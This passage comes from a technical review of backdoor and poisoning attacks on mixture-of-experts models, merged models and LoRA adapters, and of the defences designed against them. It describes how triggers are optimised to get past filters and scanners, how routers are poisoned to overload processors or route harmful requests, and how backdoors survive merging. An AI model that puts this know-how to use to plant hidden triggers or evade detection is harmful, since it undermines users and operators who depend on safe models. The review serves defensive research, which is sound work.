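Here $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's output, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those of the first expert's weighted output. As the first expert's weights grow without limit while the second's stay bounded, the first term approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. The third also approaches 0, because its numerator stays bounded while its denominator grows. The divergence therefore approaches 0.

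This holds for any selected expert with large enough weights, whether or not the router normally uses it, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes the weights that large. Wang and colleagues' measurements are more informative. When the router selected one of the two poisoned experts in DeepSeek-MoE, that expert's output was about 15 times as large on triggered prompts as on clean ones, compared with about five times in OLMoE. But averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, the pair supplied only 3.3% of the layer's output in DeepSeek-MoE and 4.2% in OLMoE, up from less than 1% in each. In Mixtral, their share rose from 24.4% to 27.1%. The paper calls such experts "dominating", which is too strong for these averages, although their share is probably much higher on the trigger tokens.

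The backdoor depends on these two experts. When Wang and colleagues restored the original weights of only these two, the attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to zero on all three models. Restoring two other experts instead made no difference. Forcing clean inputs through the poisoned experts didn't produce the malicious output, so the trigger must change the vectors that the experts receive as well as redirect tokens.

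### How much the routing contributes to BadMoE

The table shows BadMoE's attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. In the first four tasks, the attacker wants the model to output a particular label. In the last two, the attacker wants it to add an insult to its reply or to refuse an ordinary request.

| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | News topics | Emotions in tweets | Insult | Refusal |
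|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 99.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 61.6 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| OLMoE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100 | 76.3 | 100 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 100 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 92.6 | 98.8 | 99.7 |

The attack is very reliable except on tweets, where results for Mixtral and OLMoE also varied widely between runs. In the labelling tasks, accuracy without the trigger was never more than 0.7 points below a model fine-tuned on clean data. Wang and colleagues also gave each model 2,464 ordinary inputs from other sources, and only one, on DeepSeek-MoE, produced the insult by accident.

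However, much simpler backdoors did almost as well. Wang and colleagues compared the optimised trigger with a fixed phrase, and compared training only the two chosen experts with training all of them. The next table gives the success rate for the insult task and how many percentage points it fell when ONION was applied. ONION is a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less probable under a small language model.

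| Experts trained | Trigger | Mixtral, success | Mixtral, lost to ONION | OLMoE, success | OLMoE, lost to ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fixed phrase | 98.0 | 60.3 | 100 | 60.0 |
| All | Optimised | 96.3 | 3.0 | 99.8 | 17.3 |
| Chosen two | Fixed phrase | 96.2 | 61.5 | 94.8 | 56.5 |
| Chosen two | Optimised | 97.8 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 18.5 |

A fixed phrase trained into all the experts, without regard to routing, succeeded at least 98% of the time. The optimised trigger's main advantage is that it gets past the filter, and that may have little to do with routing. The attacker also selects the trigger to look natural, which doesn't require access to the router, and this experiment changes routing and naturalness together.

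Choosing rarely used experts helped in some cases. On the insult task, they gave 97.8% on Mixtral, compared with 84.5% for the most used experts and 80.8% for random ones. But less-used experts didn't always give better results. On OLMoE, the most used experts reached 94.7%, while moderately used ones gave 74.7%. Normal performance was about the same whichever experts the attacker chose, which weakens the argument that rarely used experts are needed to preserve it.

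### Defences against BadMoE

Wang and colleagues tried several general defences on the Mixtral model with the insult backdoor. BadNets here is a backdoor triggered by a fixed rare phrase and trained into the same two experts. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | BadNets | BadMoE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 100 |
| Filtering the input with ONION | 36.5 | 96.0 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 90.0 | 98.5 |
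| Pruning | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| CROW | 34.0 | 81.5 |

BadMoE was still at 92.5% after longer fine-tuning on 4,000 clean examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean examples seldom reach the poisoned experts, so fine-tuning changes those experts little. BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs a backdoor's output, missed the backdoor in all six Mixtral and OLMoE models they tested.

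They also designed two defences that use the attacker's criterion. Removing rarely used experts from every layer stopped the attack completely but badly damaged the models. Mixtral's helpfulness score fell from 5.89 to 3.27 out of 10, and OLMoE could barely summarise a conversation, so these experts are evidently needed for other inputs.

The gentler defence keeps all the experts but redirects tokens from the least used ones to the next best choice. It reduced the attack's success to 18% on Mixtral and 0.5% on OLMoE, but Mixtral's accuracy at classifying products still fell from 74.8% to 56.3%. Redirecting may work better in models with many experts, since Mixtral has only eight per layer and blocking two takes a quarter of them out of use.

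### BadSwitch: confining triggered inputs to sensitive experts

BadMoE's attacker chooses the experts first, then looks for a trigger that reaches them. In BadSwitch, the attack from *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker finds both in the same training run. The attacker fine-tunes the model on poisoned data that contains a simple temporary trigger and an extra vector, which is trained along with the model. The attacker later converts this vector into the real tokens closest to it, which become part of the final trigger.

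During the same run, the attacker records the gradients of each expert, which show how training is changing its weights. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, an expert's sensitivity is

$$\lVert \bar g_{\text{trigger}} - \bar g_{\text{clean}} \rVert + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert \bar g_{\text{trigger}} \rVert}{\lVert \bar g_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

where $\bar g_{\text{trigger}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{clean}}$ are its average gradients on triggered and clean examples, and $\alpha$ is a weighting factor. A high score means that triggered examples change this expert in a different direction from clean ones, or more strongly. The attacker selects the highest-scoring experts in each layer, such as three of the eight in Google's Switch Transformer. In a further round of training, triggered inputs can use only the selected experts, while clean inputs can use any expert.

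BadSwitch requires far more control than MoEvil. The attacker needs access to the training data and gradients, two rounds of training, and the ability to override the router. In the main experiments, half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 1% for BadMoE. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a review-writing assistant and secretly sells better reviews to its clients, and such a company already controls everything the attack requires.

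On two classification tasks, BadSwitch succeeded on 90.4% to 100% of triggered inputs across Switch Transformer, QwenMoE and DeepSeekMoE. On two text generation tasks, the range was 52.9% to 100%. On QwenMoE's long-form questions, BadSwitch reduced clean accuracy from 100% to 59.4%, while an attack that uses a topical phrase as its trigger left it at 93.9%. This contradicts the abstract's claim that BadSwitch kept the highest clean accuracy of all the attacks tested. The reported success rates also vary between tests with apparently identical settings. For film reviews on Switch Transformer, they are 90.4%, 78.4% and 69.9%.

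Choosing the experts by sensitivity made the attack more successful. On film reviews, two random selections gave success rates of only 53.4% and 42.0%. The benefit of confining triggered inputs to a few experts is less clear. The attack succeeded 90.4% of the time with three experts and 87.0% with all eight, which amounts to ordinary routing. Clean accuracy was 86.8% with three experts and 88.9% with eight.

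The confinement also raises a practical problem, because the routing rule depends on whether an input contains the trigger and a standard router has no separate mechanism for checking this. The attacker can apply the rule during training, knowing which examples are poisoned, but someone who downloads the finished weights and runs them with ordinary software won't apply it. Wang and colleagues tested an adapted BadSwitch under those conditions for the BadMoE paper, and it succeeded on between 0% and 15.7% of triggered inputs. They were promoting a rival attack, but their explanation is plausible, since a model that learns a behaviour in a few experts may not show it when the router selects others. BadSwitch therefore looks more dangerous when a dishonest operator runs the model than when the model is published for others to run.

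Zhao and colleagues tested defences only on Switch Transformer. A filter like ONION lowered the attack's success rate by 5.4 to 26.4 percentage points, depending on the task, and partial retraining on clean data lowered it by 6.9 to 15.8 points. The attack still succeeded on at least 65% of triggered inputs in every case.

### Poisoning through the training data

*BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) shows that an attacker can exploit the router in an image classifier without having the model. Some of these models divide an image into patches and discard those the router scores lowest, so a trigger in a corner of the background may never reach an expert. The attacker therefore places small copies of the trigger on the patches most likely to contain the main object, using only the image to find them. They alter some training images and labels but never see the router. With 0.05%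 of the training images poisoned, this placement raised the success rate of a black square on V-MoE, a 14.7-billion-parameter model, from 1.6% to 84.5%. With 0.1% poisoned, the attack still reached at least 88.4% when the attacker was wrong about the patch size. The abstract reports 83.2% with only 0.01% poisoned, but that result is for a much smaller model and a version of the attack that covers every patch. V-MoE stayed below 5% at that level. Discarded patches can't be the whole explanation, because ViMoE, which discards none, showed a similar improvement. Pruning barely weakened the V-MoE backdoor, but pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 93.3% to between 31.4% and 35.2%.

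"Router" can also mean a program that sends each request to one of several complete models, usually to save money on easy requests. *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (2025) tested backdoors in several such routers. It found that neural-network routers were the most vulnerable and that routers needing no training were the most robust, since they have no learned weights to corrupt. The possible harm depends on the models behind the router. In the unpoisoned systems that *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) examined, most harmful requests from AdvBench went to the weaker model, Mistral 7B, which answered all of them, while GPT-4o refused the plainly worded ones. An attacker could poison a router to send such requests to the weaker model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) adds that attackers could keep trying to poison a router that continues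 to learn from its users' requests, and that none of the systems it reviews addresses this.

Attackers can also interfere with routing without poisoning anything. They can write prompts designed to change the router's choice, an attack that *RerouteGuard* (2026) studies for routers that choose between whole models. If they control the model, they can also disable some of its experts.

### Load Hijack: a poisoned router that slows the model down

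*Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the router to change how fast a model writes, whereas BadMoE and BadSwitch change what it writes. Operators of large MoE models commonly spread the experts over several graphics processors, so the router's choice of expert also determines which processor does the work. A layer isn't finished until every processor has done its share, so if one has much more to do than the rest, the others wait.

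Suppose four processors share 1,000 expert selections evenly, so that each handles 250. If 945 of the selections instead go to experts on one processor, the other three handle about 18 each and then sit idle until the first finishes. The model does the same total work but takes longer.

Load Hijack causes this imbalance whenever an input begins with a secret trigger. The attacker changes only the router's weights and publishes the altered model. Each expert still computes what it did before, so the attack mainly threatens speed and availability. Zhang and colleagues describe BadMoE as poisoning the router too, but the latest version of BadMoE leaves the router frozen.

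The difficult part is keeping ordinary inputs away from the overloaded processor. Let $m(x)$ be the average probability that the router assigns to the target experts for the tokens of an ordinary input $x$, and let $m(\tau x)$ be the same average when the trigger $\tau$ comes first, leaving out the trigger's own tokens. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mixtral's router to make $m(\tau x)$ as large as possible, it chose the target experts every time, with or without the trigger. The loss doesn't penalize high scores on ordinary inputs, and the text after the trigger is the same in both cases, so the easiest way to raise the target experts' scores is to raise them for everything. Adding the load-balancing penalty that MoE developers normally use didn't help.

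The solution is to train on each input with and without the trigger and penalise a small difference between the two:

$$L_{\text{gap}} = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - [m(\tau x) - m(x)]\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the required gap. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a router that gives the target experts 0.95 in both cases has a loss of 0.5. Lowering the ordinary value to 0.30 brings the loss to zero. The router can make this distinction because attention passes information about the trigger on to the later tokens.

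Training has three stages. The attacker first teaches the router to avoid the target experts on ordinary inputs, then introduces the trigger and the gap loss, and finally trains the router to match the original one on ordinary inputs. After the second stage, the target experts received 91.8% of selections on triggered inputs but also 33.5% on ordinary inputs. After the third, they received 94.5% on triggered inputs and 23.4% on ordinary inputs, where the original model's share was 24.5%. Across Mixtral, Qwen and OLMoE and four collections of text, the share on triggered inputs ranged from 92.3% to 95.6%.

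Zhang and colleagues measured the slowdown on Mixtral with four processors. When all the traffic contained the trigger, the 99th-percentile wait for the first token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, was 1.43 times as long as with ordinary traffic. Throughput fell to 86% of its normal level. These effects are modest given that the overloaded processor did an estimated 49 times as much expert computation as the others, probably because the experts' calculations are only part of the work of serving a model. A smaller share of triggered traffic would presumably cause less delay.

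Altering the router also affects the models' quality somewhat. Mixtral's scores on two sets of multiple-choice questions changed by less than half a point, but Qwen's fell by almost four points without the trigger and more than seven with it. Mixtral also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text.

An operator can detect the attack by counting how many selections each processor receives. Zhang and colleagues raise an alarm when the busiest processor receives more than 1.3 times the average number. This ratio was 1.04 for ordinary traffic and 3.78 when all the traffic contained the trigger. Mixed traffic set off the alarm when at least 20% of it contained the trigger, but not when only 10% did. Retraining only the router on ordinary text, without knowledge of the trigger, brought the target experts' share of triggered selections back to 24.3%. The repair took 2.8 hours, compared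 with 8.5 for the poisoning.

The attack requires the publisher to know how the operator will distribute the experts. Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed arrangement in numerical order. They don't consider operators who choose an arrangement unknown to the publisher or move experts while the model is running.

### What the extra access buys

The table compares these attacks with MoEvil, whose author never sees a router.

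| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know or control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoEvil | One expert, before the mixture exists | The base model and typical answers for the expert's task | The mixture answers 64% to 79% of harmful requests, without a trigger |
| BadPatches | Some training images and labels | That the model is a vision mixture | At least 88% success on V-MoE with the wrong patch size |
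| BadMoE | Two experts in one layer, and the attention parts | All weights, including the router's | 62% to 100% success with fixed outputs |
| BadSwitch | The model, in two rounds of training | All weights, gradients, training data and the routing rule | 53% to 100% success, but at most 16% in a re-test without the routing rule |
| Load Hijack | The router only | All weights and the placement of experts on processors | At least 92% of triggered selections go to the target experts |

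The clearest benefit of access to the router is precision. BadMoE's attacker can test a trigger on the actual router before publishing anything, and in the finished models, the trigger reached at least one of the two poisoned experts in all 600 news articles tested. MoEvil can only make the router more likely to choose a poisoned expert. Load Hijack would hardly be possible without the router's weights, because it has to overload particular experts while leaving ordinary traffic balanced.

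It is harder to judge how much access to the router raises the success rate. BadMoE's rates are higher than MoEvil's, but its task of producing a fixed label or phrase is easier than MoEvil's task of answering any harmful request at length. BadMoE's comparison also suggests that control of the finished model matters more than knowledge of its routing, because an ordinary backdoor trained into all the experts worked just as well. An attacker using MoEvil would gain most from no longer depending on the assembler's choices, such as which safe experts to include and how to train the router.

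The white-box attacks are stealthier than MoEvil, whose expert fails any basic safety test, because they stay hidden until someone uses the trigger. Using a trigger doesn't require access to the router, but that access does help BadMoE's attacker avoid detection by a user who counts how often each expert is selected. Even when every film review contained the trigger, the router selected the poisoned experts less often than the median expert, so such a user would have seen nothing unusual.

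A defender can compare an altered copy of a public model with the original. When Wang and colleagues did this for BadMoE, they identified both poisoned experts every time, although they couldn't reliably distinguish the attack from harmless fine-tuning. Restoring those experts' original weights removed the backdoor. Someone assembling an upcycled mixture has no clean earlier version to restore. They can compare each expert with the base model, but every unpoisoned expert differs from it too.

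## Defences for merged models and mixtures of experts

Most of the defences described so far come from papers about attacks, which tested a few existing tools and usually reported that they fell short. Other researchers have designed defences specifically for combined models or the parts that go into them. These differ mainly in what the defender needs, which may be several spare models, some unlabelled data, a trusted base model or control over the training.

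### Merging as a cure

Ordinary backdoors fade in a merge, and Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed using this effect on purpose. A defender who distrusts a downloaded model averages its weights with those of other models for the same task:

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\Big(W_{\text{suspect}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} W_k\Big)$$

Averaging the weights of six models keeps only a sixth of the weight change that creates any one backdoor. The defender does not need training data or knowledge of the trigger. The other models can also contain backdoors, provided they have different triggers.

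The main experiments used BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows attack success rates in percent for five kinds of trigger. BITE uses words that already tend to occur with the target label.

| Trigger | Suspect model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
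| Rare words (BadNets) | 100 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

A clean model also gives some triggered reviews the attacker's label by mistake, so the last column is roughly the best result a defender could expect. Averaging five backdoored models weakened every backdoor more than averaging with a single clean model did, so the number of partners evidently mattered more than whether they were clean. Accuracy stayed at about 93% throughout.

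The six-model average also reduced the mean success rate from 91.0% to 2.8% on news topics. On offensive language, the rate fell only from 96.8% to 50.5%, but it was 42.4% for a clean model. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar results to BERT on film reviews.

Merging is a less effective defence when suitable clean models are scarce. After merging with one clean model trained on IMDB reviews, the rare-word backdoor still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and with one trained on Amazon reviews it succeeded 78.0% of the time. Merging with three clean models trained on different review sites lowered the rate to 13.1%. Training time also mattered, as the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time when the backdoored model had trained three times as long as its clean partner. All the models must also share an architecture and a task, and such models are easy to find for film reviews but harder to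 find for unusual tasks.

None of these five attacks is designed for merging. Averaging defeats them by shrinking the malicious change, but LoBAM, Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge are all designed to account for that shrinkage. Averaging can still defeat an attacker who expected less shrinkage, as it did with SMOKE in larger averaged merges.

Later work has narrowed the claim further. Pawlak and colleagues used merging to strengthen the attack. They combined several estimates of the same backdoor's weight change and kept only the entries whose sign agreed in all of them. In a merge of six different tasks, this method raised the success rate of plain BadNets on CIFAR100 from 2.04% to 100%. In a merge of ten CIFAR100 models, BadNets reached only 12.23% with the method, but BadMerging rose from 27.29% to 97.21%.

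In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) averaged six CLIP classifiers, each for a different task and two with backdoors. After merging, the backdoor from the satellite-image model (EuroSAT) still worked on every triggered image, and the one from the aerial-photograph model (RESISC45) worked on 86.16%. Average accuracy fell from 89.44% for the separate models to 71.46% for the merged one, so averaging reduced accuracy on the intended tasks more than it weakened the backdoors.

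The type of trigger probably explains why these backdoors survived when BadNets usually doesn't. Yang and colleagues used TrojViT, an attack designed for this kind of image network. A clean RESISC45 model already assigned 42.11% of the triggered images to the target class, one of 45. The trigger therefore seems to exploit weaknesses that exist without poisoning, much as BadMerging's does.

### Masking suspect weights

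Yang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can spread to tasks whose contributors were honest. After plain averaging, triggers worked on 73.15% of house-number photographs, compared with 36.24% for the clean model that specialised in them. Part of this increase may reflect the merged model's lower accuracy, since it misread many more house numbers anyway.

Their defence, Defence-Aware Merging (DAM), removes some of the contributors' weight changes during the merge:

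$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(M_1 \odot M_2 \odot \tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are contributor $i$'s task vector and coefficient, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The masks $M_1$ and $M_2$ have one entry for each weight in the model. If either mask is 0 for a weight, that weight returns to its value in the base model. For example, if two contributors moved a weight by +0.50 and −0.10, a zero in either mask cancels both changes. The same masks apply to every task vector, so the defender looks for suspect weights and doesn't have to decide which contributor is malicious.

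To find the masks, the defender repeats three steps. First, the defender chooses the coefficients that make the merged model most confident on ordinary unlabelled images, as AdaMerging does. Second, the defender calculates a small perturbation of the images for each task to simulate the unknown trigger. This relies on earlier findings that a perturbation calculated on a backdoored model affects the model's internal features in much the same way as the real trigger. Third, the defender adjusts the masks so that $M_1$ removes changes over which the tasks conflict and $M_2$ removes changes that make the model sensitive to the simulated trigger.

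The defender needs all the contributed models and some unlabelled images for every task, but no labels, training data or information about the trigger. Because it has no labels, the method uses entropy as its loss, which is low whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong. Entropy is therefore also low when the model confidently gives triggered images the attacker's label, which may be one reason why strong backdoors partly survive the defence.

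The next table compares DAM with three ordinary merging methods on six tasks, with two or four TrojViT backdoors in the merge. Concrete is the most accurate of the ordinary methods. All figures are percentages, and the attack success rates cover only the tasks whose models had backdoors.

| Method | Accuracy, two backdoors | Attack success, two backdoors | Accuracy, four backdoors | Attack success, four backdoors |
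|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.46 | 93.08 | 71.94 | 75.54 |
| AdaMerging | 85.47 | 73.19 | 85.60 | 41.60 |
| Concrete | 85.93 | 70.83 | 86.59 | 44.51 |
| DAM | 85.23 | 64.47 | 85.86 | 33.95 |

DAM lowers average accuracy by about 0.7 points compared with Concrete, although with two backdoors the score for recognising cars fell by almost six points. On RESISC45, DAM reduced the attack's success rate to 43.38%, about the same as for a clean model, but the EuroSAT backdoor still worked on 85.56% of triggered images. Three older defences that repair a finished model did worse than DAM and also require labelled data.

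Adding clean models reduced the attack's success more than the masks did. When Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks, the attack success rate under DAM over all six tasks fell from 35.77% to 24.52%. Clean models on their own average 24.78%, so little of the attack's effect remained. This supports Arora and colleagues' central finding, but only when the clean models do the same task as the poisoned model.

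The evidence that DAM defends against BadMerging is thin. Yang and colleagues added BadMerging to merges that already contained TrojViT backdoors, and the average attack success rate with DAM rose only from 35.77% to 36.35%. They conclude that DAM defends against it. But the comparison includes neither a separate success rate for BadMerging nor the result of the same attack without DAM, so it is hard to tell how much the masks contributed. The evidence is much clearer for Zhu and colleagues' defence, which nearly eliminated BadMerging on Cars196.

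### Subtracting a known backdoor

The subtraction defence by Pawlak and colleagues is based on their backdoor vector, the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean one. A defender can't calculate this vector for an unknown attack, because they have neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the contributor's model, but they can make their own backdoor and subtract its vector instead.

This can work only if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways. Pawlak and colleagues measured cosine similarities of 0.50 to 0.67 between the vectors of BadMerging and BadNets, about as high as between two ordinary models trained on the same data. Some of this similarity would be automatic if both calculations subtracted the same clean model. Better evidence is that adding a BadNets vector to a model with BadMerging made BadMerging more successful, although the reverse was not true.

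Pawlak and colleagues explain the similarity by inherent triggers, which exploit weaknesses in the base model. Attackers who search the same base model are likely to find related triggers. They also tested such triggers on merges of only clean models. The triggers stayed effective regardless of how many models were merged when the models had learned different tasks, but gradually weakened as more were merged when all had learned the same task.

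The defence itself has three steps:

1. The defender trains two models from the shared base on any dataset, one normally and one with a simple backdoor whose trigger is a white square.
2. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives the vector $\delta_{\text{square}}$.
3. The defender subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of this vector during the merge:

$$\theta_{\text{defended}} = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{square}}$$

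Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has two weights, the attacker's vector is (1, 0) and the defender's is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting half of the defender's vector from the attacker's leaves (0.7, −0.4). The malicious change to the first weight shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the second weight, which the attacker had left unchanged, moves by −0.4. Subtracting more would weaken the backdoor further but also disturb the model more.

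Pawlak and colleagues tested this on merges of ten models for the same task, one of which was poisoned. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after the defence, with $\lambda$ at 0.5. The "strengthened" attack combines several estimates of one backdoor, four for ViT-B/32 and five for the others. ConvNeXt is an image encoder with a different design from ViT.

| Encoder and attack | CIFAR100, before | CIFAR100, after | ImageNet100, before | ImageNet100, after |
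|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadMerging | 27.29 | 11.10 | 84.01 | 50.74 |
| ViT-B/32, strengthened | 91.95 | 64.91 | 99.93 | 99.09 |
| ViT-L/14, strengthened | 32.21 | 1.06 | 94.10 | 56.79 |
| ConvNeXt, BadMerging | 11.03 | 6.91 | 3.97 | 1.39 |
| ConvNeXt, strengthened | 100 | 96.99 | 99.99 | 72.98 |

The defence reduced accuracy by less than one point in every row. A gentler setting of 0.1 had almost no effect on accuracy, but it reduced BadMerging's success rate on ImageNet100 only to 78.84%.

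The protection is much less impressive. With the defence in place, BadMerging still succeeded about half the time where it had been most dangerous, and results varied widely between runs. The abstract says the defence works even against entirely unknown backdoors, but the appendix more accurately calls it a simple baseline. All the reported results come from merges for a single task, and none cover merges of different tasks, where BadMerging almost always succeeded. Pawlak and colleagues also leave language models to future work.

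### Third-party adapters

Many contributors publish a LoRA adapter instead of a whole model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied how to check an adapter before using it. The test adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as prompt injections or benign. A backdoored adapter labelled an injection as benign if the injection began with a citation of a certain RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards.

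The backdoor was broader than its training examples. In a strongly backdoored adapter, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time, but similarly worded citations of other technical standards did so only 17% of the time. The adapter had learned to react to "RFC" rather than to citations in general.

Lelle's behavioural detector exploits this breadth. The defender places each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter labels the injections benign. The phrase that worked best on a clean adapter fooled it 2% of the time, compared with 100% for a strongly backdoored one. The detector raises an alarm if one phrase succeeds far more often than the average or if the average is unusually high. The defender needs the base model, the adapter, labelled examples of its task and a few clean adapters to set the thresholds.

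The detector flagged all 30 backdoored adapters and none of the four clean ones, even when the list contained other RFC citations but not the real trigger. When the list contained no RFC citations, the two measures caught 25 and 26 of the 30 and missed only weak backdoors. The thresholds also worked on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. However, four clean adapters are very few for estimating the false alarm rate, and all four were for the same task.

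The method's main weakness is that a defender who guesses the wrong family of triggers may learn nothing from it. Lelle trained three more adapters to respond to a different trigger, a phrase that claimed an administrator's authorisation. They reacted to close variants of that phrase and to almost nothing else. When the list contained no related phrase, the first measure couldn't tell these adapters from a clean one, and the second clearly flagged only two of the three.

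Inspecting the weights avoids the guessing. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the size of the weight changes varied more from one matrix to another in backdoored adapters than in clean ones. This measure alone correctly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones, across all 34, without running them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thresholds also had to be reset for each adapter rank, so Lelle recommends the behavioural test as more portable.

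Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to disarm a backdoored adapter instead of detecting it. Their method, *LoRA-Patch*, concerns backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. It starts from earlier research on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal vector for harmful prompts and its average for harmless ones:

$$r_l = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h_l) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h_l)$$

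where $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$. In their tests on Llama 3.1, a clean adapter turned this direction somewhat away from that of the base model, and five backdoored adapters turned it much further. The defender sees this without knowing the trigger.

LoRA-Patch then pushes the model back while it runs. In each of the last eight layers, it replaces $h_l$ with

$$h_l + \alpha_b\, b_l + \alpha_o\, o_l$$

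Here $b_l$ is the trusted base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The vector $o_l$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to $b_l$, also scaled to length 1, and $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_o$ set the strength of the push. The patch does not change the weights of the base model or the adapter. Preparing it takes under 20 seconds and requires a trusted base model, access to internal activations and small sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

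For adapters trained on school mathematics, LoRA-Patch reduced the average success rate of five backdoors from 76.77% to 38.97% on Llama 3 8B and from 78.18% to 50.11% on Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell by about two points. Fine-tuning, pruning and CROW barely lowered the success rates. LoRA-Patch was less effective on adapters for commonsense questions, and on Mistral the rate fell only from 78.59% to 71.12%. Because LoRA-Patch pushes every input towards refusal, the patched model might also refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which these accuracy tests wouldn't show.

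An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it further. Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters to keep their refusal direction close to the base model's. With the rare-word trigger, the attack success rate after patching rose from 21.21% to 60.61%. Across the five attacks, the average relative reduction in success rate fell from 55.58% to 21.50%.

Both studies test one adapter at a time on its base model, and neither reports results for merges of several contributors' adapters. Lelle notes that the weight measure is unavailable once an adapter has been merged into the base model. A defender who has the original base model could subtract its weights to recover the adapter, but after a merge of several adapters this would recover only their sum. LoRA-Patch would be easier to apply to a merge, since it needs only the activations of the base and the finished model. However, the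 honest contributors' training would also rotate the refusal direction, which could hide the effect of one poisoned adapter. Checking adapters before merging wouldn't reveal a backdoor that becomes active only afterwards, as in MergeBackdoor.

### Protecting the routing of harmful requests

The safety of a mixture of experts (MoE) can depend on which experts process a harmful request, a weakness that ordinary models lack. Earlier studies found that in MoE models with safety training, harmful requests consistently activate particular experts, and that disabling those experts makes the model much less safe. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) show that fine-tuning can accidentally have a similar effect. During fine-tuning, the router began sending harmful requests to different experts, even when the training data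 was harmless. The further the routing drifted, the more harmful requests the models answered.

SafeMoE, the defence they propose, penalises this drift. Leaving out a setting that adjusts its strictness, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean}_{x,\,l}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{(l)}_{\text{original}}(x)\ \big\|\ p^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, and $p^{(l)}$ lists the weights that the router in layer $l$ gives to the experts at the last token of that request. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists. If a router with two experts originally gave them 0.7 and 0.3 and now gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18.

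The defender stores the original routing of 100 harmful requests, fine-tunes the model as usual, and periodically adds a step that reduces the penalty. This makes training only about 2% longer. The defender needs full control of the fine-tuning and a copy of the model from when it was still safe. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers would have both.

In the experiments, the attacker is a customer who slips harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. The table shows harmfulness scores in percent. The first two models were trained on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, and the others on harmful examples alone.

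| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

SafeMoE's results are strong. On the summaries, the best competing defence left OLMoE at 13 and DeepSeek at 25. SafeMoE's weakest score was 17, for OLMoE on a database task. The models lost little of what they had learned from the ordinary examples.

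None of these experiments involved a poisoned contributed expert. All eight models came from laboratories that had trained the experts together and given the whole model safety training. SafeMoE preserves routing that was safe to begin with. In an upcycled mixture with a MoEvil expert, the router favours that expert as soon as the router is trained, so there is no safe original routing to copy. Applying SafeMoE to such a mixture could preserve the harmful routing during later training. SafeMoE would be more useful to an assembler who had already established that the mixture was safe and wanted to keep it so.

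SafeMoE also leaves a model dependent on its router for safety, the weakness that Liang and colleagues found in ordinary safety training. SEAL addresses this dependence by strengthening the shared experts, which are always active. MoEvil's four-expert mixtures have no shared experts, so an assembler would have to change the architecture before using SEAL against that attack.

### Defences and the attacks they have faced

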